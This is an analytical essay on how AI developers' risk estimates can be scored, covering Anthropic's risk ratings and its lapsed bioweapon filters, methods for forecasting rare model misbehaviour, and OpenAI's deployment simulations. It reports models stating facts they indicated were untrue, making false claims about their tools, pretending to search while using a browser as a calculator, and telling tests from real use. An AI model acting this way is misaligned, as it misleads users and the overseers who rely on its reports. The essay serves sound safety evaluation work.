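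The February rating of automated research could later be checked in a different way. Anthropic had partly justified "very low" by saying that Opus 4.6 was far from being able to fully automate research and development. METR later investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research at the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

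Anthropic's threshold for a dramatic acceleration is progress at twice the pace before AI assistance. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the company had probably crossed it. The range of 1.3 to 3 leaves this uncertain because it includes values both below and above two. METR's baseline also differs from Anthropic's, because researchers were already using some AI assistance in 2024 and 2025.

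The investigation does not refute the February rating, because faster research is not a catastrophe and the investigation covered later models than Opus 4.6. But it supports METR's complaint in May that Anthropic had not given enough evidence for "very low". Anthropic's wording has shifted here too. The February rating was "very low", but in September Anthropic wrote that it would "continue to assess the model's risk as low" in automated AI research.

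### The missing filters

The clearest failure concerned biological weapons. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone build them. In February, it listed these filters first among its protections against known types of chemical and biological weapons, and rated the remaining risk "very low but not negligible". Anthropic then disclosed in its August report that the filters had not been running on chats by contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. One of the premises of the February rating had therefore been partly false for nine months when Anthropic published it.

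How much this raised the risk depends on who was using the unfiltered chats. Suppose that filters reduce the risk from each chat tenfold and that 1% of chats were unfiltered. If people with bad intentions were no more common among the contractors than elsewhere, the total risk would have been about 9% higher than Anthropic thought. If everyone with bad intentions had used the unfiltered chats, the total risk would have been ten times as high as Anthropic thought. A rating as coarse as "very low" might still be right despite the first error, and perhaps even the second.

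The number of chats is not reassuring. By the rule of three, 133 million independent chats without a catastrophe would put the risk below about one in 44 million per chat. But a risk at that limit would still mean an average of about three catastrophes in another 133 million chats. The calculation also assumes that any harm would have appeared by now, although someone who got help in early 2026 might need years to make a weapon.

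The gap is better evidence about Anthropic's reasoning than about its rating. The company believed that a protection was in place, but for eleven months it was wrong about some of the traffic. Anyone estimating the chance that another of its safety arguments contains a mistake can count this case. However, it is not a random sample, because readers are more likely to hear about a protection that failed than about the ones that worked.

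Most of what outsiders know about these failures comes from Anthropic itself. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi considered the August report moderately good news, provided the company was not silently leaving out the worst mistakes. He would have expected mistakes at least as bad, and had not expected Anthropic to disclose them all. Comparing companies by the number of incidents they report would penalise the ones that search hardest, because a developer that searches hundreds of millions of transcripts and publishes what it finds will report more incidents than one that doesn't look.

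## Have numerical forecasts about AI matched what happened?

Ratings such as "very low" cannot be scored, but AI developers have also published numerical forecasts of how often their own models will misbehave. Inventing a fact does far less harm than a catastrophe, but chatbots do it often enough to count. If a developer forecasts that a model will make false claims about its tools in 200 of every 100,000 replies, each reply has a forecast probability of 0.2%, and a few hundred thousand replies are enough to check it.

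### From a thousand queries to a hundred thousand

Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, but people then send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict from a small test how a model would behave across many more queries. Their method relies on the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. It might refuse to explain how to make chlorine gas 9,999 times and then explain it once. They call the chance that a query produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability.

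Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Drawing on the statistics of extreme values, Jones and colleagues assume that for large $n$

$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k},$$

and they fit $C$ and $k$ to the ten test queries with the highest probabilities. Suppose that $Q(100)$ is one in a million, or $10^{-6}$, and $Q(1{,}000)$ is one in 10,000, or $10^{-4}$. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the formula shrinks it by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. It becomes 2.67 for 10,000 queries, a probability of 1 in 464, and 1.78 for 100,000 queries, or 1 in 60. The forecast is sensitive to the starting figures. If $Q(1{,}000)$ were 1 in 20,000 instead, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall to 1 in 162.

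To test the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Among forecasts of misuse that used 900 queries to predict the result for 90,000, 86% were that close.

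The average error was much worse, at 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of 50. If both results cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Many of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the forecasts were off by less than two percentage points on average. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the test queries instead of the ten worst.

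Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance that at least one of up to 500,000 queries would produce a particular harmful answer. With 1,000 test queries, their forecasts were off by a factor of 20 on average, compared with about 300 for the simpler method.

These experiments test the extrapolation, but not how well it forecasts real use. The larger sets of queries were simulated, came from the same source as the test queries, and contained at most about a thousand times as many. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real users may change what they ask once a new model comes out, and that attackers may adapt to it.

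### Measuring one rare answer

Measuring how likely a model is to give a harmful answer can take a huge number of samples. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B looked equally safe when they gave only their most probable answer, with each giving a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

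Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples by making an unsafe version of the model. They alter its internal activity so that it refuses less often, then correct for the change. If $x_i$ is the $i$-th of $k$ answers from the unsafe version, and $h_i$ is 1 if that answer is harmful and 0 if not, the estimate for the original model is

$$\hat p=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{P_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\,h_i.$$

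Suppose the unsafe version gives 100 harmful answers in 500, and each of those is 2,000 times less probable in the original. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original is then (100/500)/2,000, or one in 10,000. At that rate, 500 samples from the original would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers. In the researchers' experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to get matching results.

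However, the estimate applies to one exact wording of a request. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change the probability by several powers of ten. A forecast for real use therefore also depends on how people phrase their requests.

### Rehearsing a release on old conversations

OpenAI has used real conversations to address this problem, and published an early version of its method in December 2025. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the full procedure. The researchers take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, remove the last reply from each, and have the unreleased model write a new one. Another AI model then grades the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the share of replies showing each kind is the forecast. After the release, the same grader examines real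 conversations with the new model.

Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise that it is being tested, and recognising a test could change its behaviour. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified at least 98.9% of conversations from traditional tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations and about 5% of simulated ones.

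The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were compared with about 700,000 conversations from March 2026. The table gives rates for eight of the 20 categories, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model (GPT-5.2) | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating facts it has indicated are untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| False claims about its tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
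| Disallowed sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Support for extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

Some of these forecasts were accurate. For example, the simulation correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple. But it also predicted that GPT-5.4 would use the browser as a calculator much less often than GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.4 did so three times as often. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. It amounts to roughly 250 cases in 700,000 conversations, which is too many for chance to explain the error.

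The forecasts were too low in 12 of the 20 categories and too high in seven. For the 11 kinds of disallowed content taken together, the actual rate was 1.4 times the forecast.

### Were the forecasts better than assuming no change?

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. For GPT-5.4, assuming that the model would behave like GPT-5.2 would have been about as accurate. In the published rates for the 20 categories, both methods have a median error of a factor of about 1.5, but the largest error was a factor of 21 for the simulation, compared with 5.6 for assuming no change.

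Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the forecast and actual rates for three releases. This mostly shows that the relative frequency of different kinds of misbehaviour changes little from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4, the correlation is 0.88 when the simulation supplies the forecast and 0.87 when the previous model's rates are used instead.

Williams and colleagues preregistered the comparison of their method with the previous rates, and they report that their method did not perform better. They used the logarithmic score, averaged over the categories.

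| Version of the forecasts | When they fixed it | Average score against previous rates | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Before GPT-5.4's release | Slightly worse | 0.64 |
| Updated | After release, before they saw the outcomes | Slightly better | 0.20 |
| Corrected | After they saw the outcomes | Slightly worse | 0.66 |

Only the original forecasts predate the release. Before making the last correction, Williams and colleagues found that they had copied one of GPT-5.2's rates as 74 instead of 267.7. Correcting the number made the previous rates a better forecast, and the simulation's apparent advantage disappeared. This shows that the two methods performed similarly and that the score depends strongly on common behaviours. The simulation lost more points for its forecast of untrue statements, which was off by a factor of 2.5, than for its forecast about the calculator, which was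 off by a factor of 21.

The simulation did better against OpenAI's usual method, which uses difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Its forecasts were closer to what happened in six of the nine categories where OpenAI could compare the two. The p-value was 0.13 for the original forecasts and 0.047 for the corrected ones, but Williams and colleagues say the corrected result should not count as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

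Before a release, a developer can see which categories the simulation predicts will change. For GPT-5.4, the forecast differed from the previous rate by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and it was closer to the outcome than the previous rate in only four of them, which is no better than chance. OpenAI argues that the most important categories are those whose rates actually change a lot, and the simulation was closer in eight of the 11 that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That test is less fair, because nobody could have picked out those 11 beforehand, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on categories chosen because they changed.

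The simulation is better at predicting whether a rate will rise or fall. Across three releases, OpenAI could compare the two methods in 13 cases where the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in seven. One reason may be that these predictions compare two simulations, so an error that affects both cancels out. For harassment, the simulated rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were 37.6 and 36.5, while the actual rates were 56.0 and 63.4. Both simulated rates were far too low, but the prediction that little would change was correct.

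### Why the calculator forecast failed

Williams and colleagues investigated their errors by running GPT-5.4 again on its own conversations. The rates in a realistic simulation should have matched those in real use. They often differed, and this mismatch caused most of the largest errors. Without it, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. Changes in what users asked mattered less.

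They suspect that the errors arose mainly because they had not generated the simulated replies with the software that serves ChatGPT users. They have since fixed this. The explanation is plausible, but they found it after seeing the errors, so only forecasts for later models can show whether the fix worked.

Tests are harder to make realistic when a model does more than talk. An AI agent that writes software may take hundreds of steps, change files and contact other computers. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools, with access to the original files and records of earlier tool use. At first, a model asked to tell real from simulated work mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6% of the time. With all the added information, it did so 49.5%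 of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI now uses simulations of this kind for its newest models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Anyone with access to records of both models in real use could check this by comparing their rates of serious misbehaviour.

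Agents can also fail in ways that appear only over a long task. OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after several incidents, then built new tests from those incidents. It concluded that tests should cover tasks as long as those the model does in practice. A simulation that replaces only the last reply may miss a problem that builds up over hundreds of steps.

### Misbehaviour too rare to simulate

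OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Even that limit is optimistic, because if a behaviour never appears in 200,000 simulated messages, its true rate could still be as high as one in 67,000 by the rule of three. If a model sends a billion replies a day, a behaviour that occurs in one in 200,000 of them would occur about 5,000 times a day.

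Williams and colleagues also looked for kinds of misbehaviour that they had not listed. They found none in GPT-5.4's real conversations, and they calculate that they would probably have noticed any that occurred in more than about one in 35,000 replies. This calculation assumes that their search never misses a behaviour that appears at least ten times. The only evidence for this assumption is that, in hindsight, the search would have found the calculator habit before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it.

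For rarer events, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling conversations that are more likely to go wrong and then correcting for the selection, much as Angell and colleagues correct for their unsafe model. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies another rare-event method to replies that use extreme amounts of computing resources, in ten open models and two leading commercial ones. These methods can estimate how often a known kind of failure occurs, but somebody still has to decide which kinds to look for.

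### Can outsiders make the same forecasts?

OpenAI's best forecasts depend on private conversations, so outsiders can't repeat them. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute, WildChat, which contains conversations that users of older models agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They had newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the results with real use.

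The estimates were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate 95% of the time. An error of that size would turn a rate of 10 per 100,000 into 110, or into less than 1. The errors were about 37 times as large for six kinds of misbehaviour, mostly involving tools and longer tasks, as for the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so it contains few situations in which such misbehaviour could arise.

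Public data could therefore help an outside auditor notice a large error in a developer's figures for ordinary chat. It would be much less useful for checking figures about agents, whose failures can do more damage.

### What forecasters expected in 2022

People outside the AI companies have mostly forecast AI progress, and the best record covers the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast threats to humanity. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports results for the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by mid-2025.

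Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability each group gave to what happened on three tests of AI models and in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (knowledge of many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
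| AI reaches gold-medal level at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These questions asked about quantities, such as a score or a year. The forecasts can still be checked for calibration, although they can't be grouped by probability as rain forecasts can. If each figure is the forecast probability of a result at least as good as the actual one, a calibrated forecaster's figures should be spread evenly between 0% and 100% over many questions, with about one in ten below 10%. Three of the superforecasters' four figures are below 10%, and all eight figures in the table are below 50%.

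The experts did better on all four questions, each of which favours them by a factor of two to four. Rapid progress in AI raised all the results together, so the table may be closer to one piece of evidence than to four. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the probabilities would give 1 in 500 for the experts and 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters, which would favour the experts by a factor of 65.

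The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters on all six questions, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about green technology, so their better AI forecasts don't show that they understood technology better. Both groups expected green technology to advance faster than it did. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. The experts' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air was 60 times the actual amount, and the superforecasters' was 32 times. These forecasts are single quantities, so they show how large the errors were but not whether the forecasters were overconfident.

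Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of the educated public, whose typical score would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of participants. However, individual forecasters did not beat two simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a lot, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend.

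As with OpenAI's simulation, careful forecasters struggled to beat the assumption that nothing would change. The institute explains that many questions concerned improbable events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly. Assuming no change works well on such questions, but it would give no warning of a catastrophe.

### Does accuracy on short questions carry over to catastrophes?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who write Normal Tech, objected in 2024 that skill on short-term questions is no evidence of being able to forecast rare catastrophes. An AI catastrophe has no precedent, unlike most events that happen within a few years. A forecaster can also get a good Brier score while estimating small probabilities poorly.

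The tournament provides a partial test of whether short-term and long-term forecasting take the same skill. If they do, the people who were most accurate on the short-term questions should also have come closest to the truth about long-term risks, and their estimates of those risks should differ from other people's unless everyone was right. The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and estimates of any long-term risk, so the more accurate forecasters were about as worried as the rest.

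This result supports the objection, but it would also be likely if the tournament had measured skill badly. With 169 people, a correlation has to be at least about 0.15 to stand out from chance. Luck also has a large effect on scores when there are only 38 questions, many of them related, and it makes any real correlation look weaker. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, so there was little variation in skill between groups.

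A forecaster's record on ordinary events still seems to be some evidence about her forecasts of catastrophes. Bad miscalibration on ordinary events is a reason to doubt those forecasts, but a good record is only weak support for them. OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.4 show why, even though they concern everyday behaviour. Half of them were off by a factor of about 1.5 or less, but no one could have told from those that the calculator forecast was off by a factor of 21.

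Defenders of such tournaments reply that people will argue about catastrophic risks anyway, and that published probabilities at least show where the disagreements are. Defenders can also wait for harder questions to resolve. The institute's next set resolves in 2030 and includes questions on nuclear weapons, epidemics and the arrival of human-level AI.

One of these questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.09 and do little to show which group forecasts better.

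## How can a risk estimate be written so that it can be scored later?

For other people to score a risk estimate later, its author has to specify the event, how severe it must be, the period, the exposure (how much use of which models the estimate covers), the safeguards assumed, who decides what happened, and how to record revisions. A developer that rates a risk "very low" doesn't specify who will judge the rating or when. Asking whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists is an odd way to measure technical progress, but it does establish in advance who decides the answer and when.

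Here is an invented entry for an AI developer. It is a ladder of three increasingly severe events.

| Item | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Event | One of our models gains access to another organisation's computer system without permission |
| Severity and probability | Any such access: 20%. Access that causes over $10 million in damage: 2%. Over $1 billion: 0.05% |
| What counts as damage | Repair costs, lost income and compensation within a year of the access, but not falls in share prices |
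| Period | The access begins between 1 January and 30 June 2027 |
| Exposure | All our models, in tests and internal work as well as public use, and about 100 million tasks with network access |
| Assumed safeguards | Isolated networks in tests and cyber filters in public use. The event counts even if they are off |
| Who decides | An outside auditor who searches our records and reports by 30 September 2028 |
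| Revisions | The forecast of 1 January counts. We date later changes and publish them beside it |

Some of these details prevent disputes that have already come up. Excluding share prices avoids the argument over whether DeepSeek's effect on technology companies was damage. The auditor's deadline is late because Anthropic took seven months to discover its earliest known break-in. The auditor must also search the records, because otherwise a developer could score well by never looking for break-ins.

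The entry counts break-ins that happen while a safeguard is off. If these break-ins voided the forecast, the developer would avoid a bad score for mistakes like the one that left Anthropic's bioweapon filters off for some chats for eleven months. A developer that wants to show how well its safeguards work can publish a second estimate that applies only while they are running.

The chance of at least one break-in grows with the number of tasks. If each task carries the same independent risk, tripling the number of tasks raises a 20% chance to 49%. The auditor should therefore record how many tasks the models actually did.

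Even a vague fear can be written as a question with a clear answer. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) defined what it would mean for AI systems to start taking power away from citizens. One of several events that would count is AI systems preventing at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. The researchers also imagined cases in which their wording would give the wrong answer, which is a useful check for any entry.

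### Scoring the ladder

Suppose that in March a model breaks into a university's server and causes $200,000 in damage. The developer, which forecast a 20% chance of any access, gets a logarithmic penalty of $-\ln 0.20$, or 1.61. A rival that forecast 60% gets 0.51. Without a break-in, the penalties would have been 0.22 for the developer and 0.92 for the rival.

One break-in favours the rival estimate by a factor of only three. But if break-ins happened in four of six half-years, and the half-years were independent, the record would favour it by a factor of about 20.

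The 2% and 0.05% estimates partly depend on the 20%. Dividing each by the next larger estimate shows how severe the developer expects the damage to be. The developer's estimates imply a 10% chance of more than $10 million in damage if there is any access, and a 2.5% chance that damage exceeds $1 billion if it exceeds $10 million. If those two figures are right but the chance of access is really 60%, the 2% and 0.05% estimates should be 6% and 0.15%.

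However, a record of break-ins does not test the 10% or the 2.5%. The extra break-ins might all be trivial, in which case 2% could still be right. It would take about 85 half-years with a break-in to notice that the 10% should be 20%, though pooling incidents from many developers would help. Testing the 0.05% directly would take about 20,000 half-years. A developer that has forecast break-ins very accurately could therefore still be wrong by a factor of a hundred about the chance of billion-dollar damage.

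Adding separate penalties for the three estimates would count the same disaster several times. If damage exceeded $1 billion, the penalties would be 1.61, 3.91 and 7.60, or 13.12 in total. It is better to score the 20%, the 10% only if there was access, and the 2.5% only if damage exceeded $10 million. Those penalties are 1.61, 2.30 and 3.69. They total 7.60, the same as the penalty for the 0.05% alone.

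### Early signs of distant events

An auditor can settle the invented entry within two years, but a forecast about 2100 can't be settled that soon. One response is to forecast earlier events that would change the long-term estimate. In a conditional tree, a forecaster estimates the probability of an earlier event and the probability of the final outcome with and without that event.

Suppose a forecaster gives an AI catastrophe by 2100 a probability of 2%. She thinks there is a 20% chance of a certain warning sign by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 6% if it appeared. Her estimate without the sign must then be 1%, because

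$$0.2\times6\%+0.8\times1\%=2\%.$$

Learning whether the sign appeared would lower her expected Brier score for the catastrophe from 0.0196 to 0.0192. By this measure, it would remove about 2% of her uncertainty.

McCaslin and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about signs that would change their estimates of human extinction from AI by 2100. They turned the answers into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters made the conditional forecasts. The researchers compared 13 of these questions with ten popular AI questions from forecasting sites by the share of uncertainty that each answer would remove on average. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular questions. Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average (p = 0.025).

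Answering the best question, on whether AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual, would remove only 6.3% of the uncertainty. The best of the popular questions would remove 0.28%. The sample was very small, and the forecasters spent at most a minute on each question. The method also took a lot of work, since it required interviewing each participant for about an hour before anyone wrote a question.

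A deeper weakness is that these figures describe what forecasters expect to change their minds, and forecasters may be wrong about what a sign means. In 2030, an evaluator can score the 20% and see whether the forecaster moves to 6% or 1%. Nobody can yet check whether 6% was the right estimate, and nobody will ever be able to score her forecast for the branch that did not happen. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public forecast the extinction question, four of the early signs, and extinction with and without each sign. The series closes in 2100.

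### Forecasting other forecasters

Reciprocal scoring scores forecasters without waiting for the event. In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide skilled forecasters into two groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Closer predictions earn larger prizes. A forecaster who expects the other group to research the question carefully and report its best estimate should do the same, since that is her best way to predict its median.

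Forecasters can also earn this reward without doing careful work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who win a prize only if they all forecast the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. In each case, nobody gains by being the only one to change their answer. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and expect such modelling to lead everyone to the same number, their best choice is to do it too.

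Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring in a randomised experiment on questions whose answers could be checked. Forecasters under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored against the outcomes, and both groups were more accurate than a third group that had no incentive to be accurate. In a second study, superforecasters used the method to rank 13 American government policies by their effect on deaths from COVID-19. These effects cannot be observed directly, because nobody can see how many people would have died under a different policy.

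Reciprocal scoring can penalise a forecaster for being right before others. A forecaster who believes the risk is 5% but expects the other group's median to be 1% will score best by answering 1%. A superforecaster in the 2022 tournament who correctly expected AI to reach gold-medal level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 would probably have received a very poor reciprocal score, because the others thought it very unlikely.

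Private information creates a similar problem. Karger and colleagues suggest addressing it with large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people in the other group has an independent 10% chance of finding the same obscure article, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one of them will. But one person who finds it will barely change the group's median unless she persuades her teammates.

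*Improving judgments of existential risk* recommends reciprocal scoring for threats to humanity's survival, and argues that it would be worth using even if the gains were modest and limited to planning one to five years ahead. That aim is reasonable, but two groups can make the same mistake about an event without precedent, and they would then earn good scores for agreeing. It is best to treat a reciprocal score as a check on effort and to publish it separately from any score based on outcomes.

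### Splitting a harm into steps

Another way to make a distant harm testable is to estimate the steps that lead to it. The research organisation SaferAI set out a procedure for this in December 2025. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, such as criminals attacking small companies.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage.
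3. Estimate these figures for attackers who do not use AI.
4. Choose measurable signs of what an AI model can do, such as test scores.
5. Ask experts how each figure would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the figures by drawing thousands of random values from the experts' ranges.

The result is a range of possible damage, and so a probability that damage exceeds a stated amount. In simplified form, with invented numbers and without the ranges, the calculation looks like this:

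| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts per group per year | 20 | 40 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 20% | 30% |
| Chance of then taking control of it | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of then locking the files | 40% | 40% |
| Damage per successful attack | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected damage per year | $10 million | $30 million |

If criminals adopt the model and annual damage stays at $10 million, the analysts have probably made a mistake, and they can count attempts and break-ins to find it. Murray and colleagues list this as a benefit of using numbers, because a prediction that uses a word like "significantly" is much harder to prove wrong.

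They also tested whether an expert reviewer would notice bad estimates. They falsified three of twelve probabilities and gave all twelve, with reasons, to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to the three false ones. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and noticing a planted error is easier than knowing that the other nine figures are right.

Small steps are easier to estimate, but analysts have to choose particular routes to harm and may miss some that an expert would have allowed for in a single overall guess. Murray and colleagues also warn that their method probably underestimates the total risk when a few huge losses make up most of it, because the experts' ranges describe uncertainty about average damage. The method therefore suits the $10 million level of the invented ladder better than the $1 billion level.

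*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method behind the nuclear estimates discussed earlier. Assessors start with what an AI system can do, what it knows and what it has access to, then trace how each could lead to harm in society. They write down their assumptions as they go. They have too little data for exact figures, so they place each probability in a broad band, typically covering a factor of ten.

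A risk estimate given as a band can still fail a test against outcomes. Suppose assessors put the probability of a kind of failure between 0.1% and 1%, and it happens in four of 100 independent cases. Even at the top of the band, the chance of four or more failures is only 1.8%. To calculate a logarithmic score, the assessors would also need to name a single probability within the band before the outcomes are known.

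### Why calibrated steps can give a wrong product

Suppose an attack has three stages, and tests on a large sample of attackers show that 10% succeed at each. Multiplying the three rates gives a 0.1% chance that an attacker completes all three stages. This is correct only if attackers who succeed at one stage are no more or less likely than others to succeed at the next.

Now suppose that a fifth of the attackers are skilled and succeed at any stage 40% of the time, while the rest succeed 2.5% of the time. The average is still 10% at every stage, so all three estimates are perfectly calibrated. But the chance of passing all three is

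$$0.2\times0.4^3+0.8\times0.025^3\approx1.28\%,$$

about 13 times the product. Most attackers who pass the opening stage are skilled, so they do much better than average later. The product can also be too high, for example if a break-in alerts the defenders and makes the next stage harder.

Estimating each stage only for attackers who have passed the earlier ones fixes this. In this example, the probabilities are then 10%, 32.5% and 39.4%, and their product is 1.28%. Murray and colleagues do ask for such conditional probabilities, but a laboratory test of one stage usually starts everybody at that stage, so it measures the 10% success rate among all attackers.

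The number of attempts can also depend on the chance of success, since easy attacks attract more criminals. Suppose that half of all years have 10 attempts with a 1% chance of success each, and the other half have 100 attempts with a 10% chance each. Multiplying the average number of attempts (55) by the average chance of success (5.5%) gives about three successful attacks a year, but the true average is about five. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out this connection.

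Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) find in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies. They recommend Bayesian networks, which show which events affect which others, and copulas, which are formulas that link several uncertain quantities without changing the estimate for each one. Both require further estimates of how strongly the steps are connected, and there is little data on that either. When an analyst cannot estimate the connection, reporting the product under several assumptions is safer than assuming independence.

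### Should developers set numerical limits?

A risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, on how much estimated risk is acceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from other industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable if it exceeds 1 in 10,000 per plant-year. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators very rarely use thresholds stated only in words.

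Setting a limit beforehand makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing an estimate, that the risk was acceptable all along. Numerical limits also make it possible to apply the same standard to cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that AI developers' thresholds are "rarely quantitative", which leaves outsiders unsure what evidence would trigger stronger safeguards. It advised Anthropic to adopt quantitative thresholds tied to risk, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to make theirs measurable. This advice reflects an expert panel's judgement, and the index does not test whether numerical limits make developers safer.

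The comparison with aviation is also limited. Engineers can combine the known failure rates of an aircraft's parts, but Wisakanto and colleagues point out that a modern AI model does not divide easily into parts that anyone can test separately. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues considered estimates of AI risk too unreliable to determine decisions. They recommended using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds. A developer would work out what a model would have to be able to do for the risk to exceed the limit, then test for that ability.

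A single figure can be misleadingly precise when it is close to a limit. Suppose the limit for damage above $1 billion is 0.1% per half-year, and the developer's best guess is 0.05%. If the developer is 95% sure that the true risk is within a factor of ten of that guess, and its uncertainty is lognormal, there is a 28% chance that the true risk exceeds the limit. The mean of that distribution is almost exactly 0.1%. The developer would pass comfortably if its best guess were compared with the limit, but only barely if the mean were, so the rule should specify which figure to use. Replacing 0.05% with "very low" would hide this problem without reducing the uncertainty.

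Developers may also fear that a published number would help someone sue them. If a developer gives a 2% chance of damage above $10 million and the damage happens, a claimant could cite the forecast as evidence that the developer foresaw it. It is unclear how much this adds to the legal risk, because developers already describe these dangers in writing. A developer could instead give a dated forecast to a regulator and publish it after the forecast period ends. The forecast could still be scored, but people deciding whether to use the model would not see it in time.

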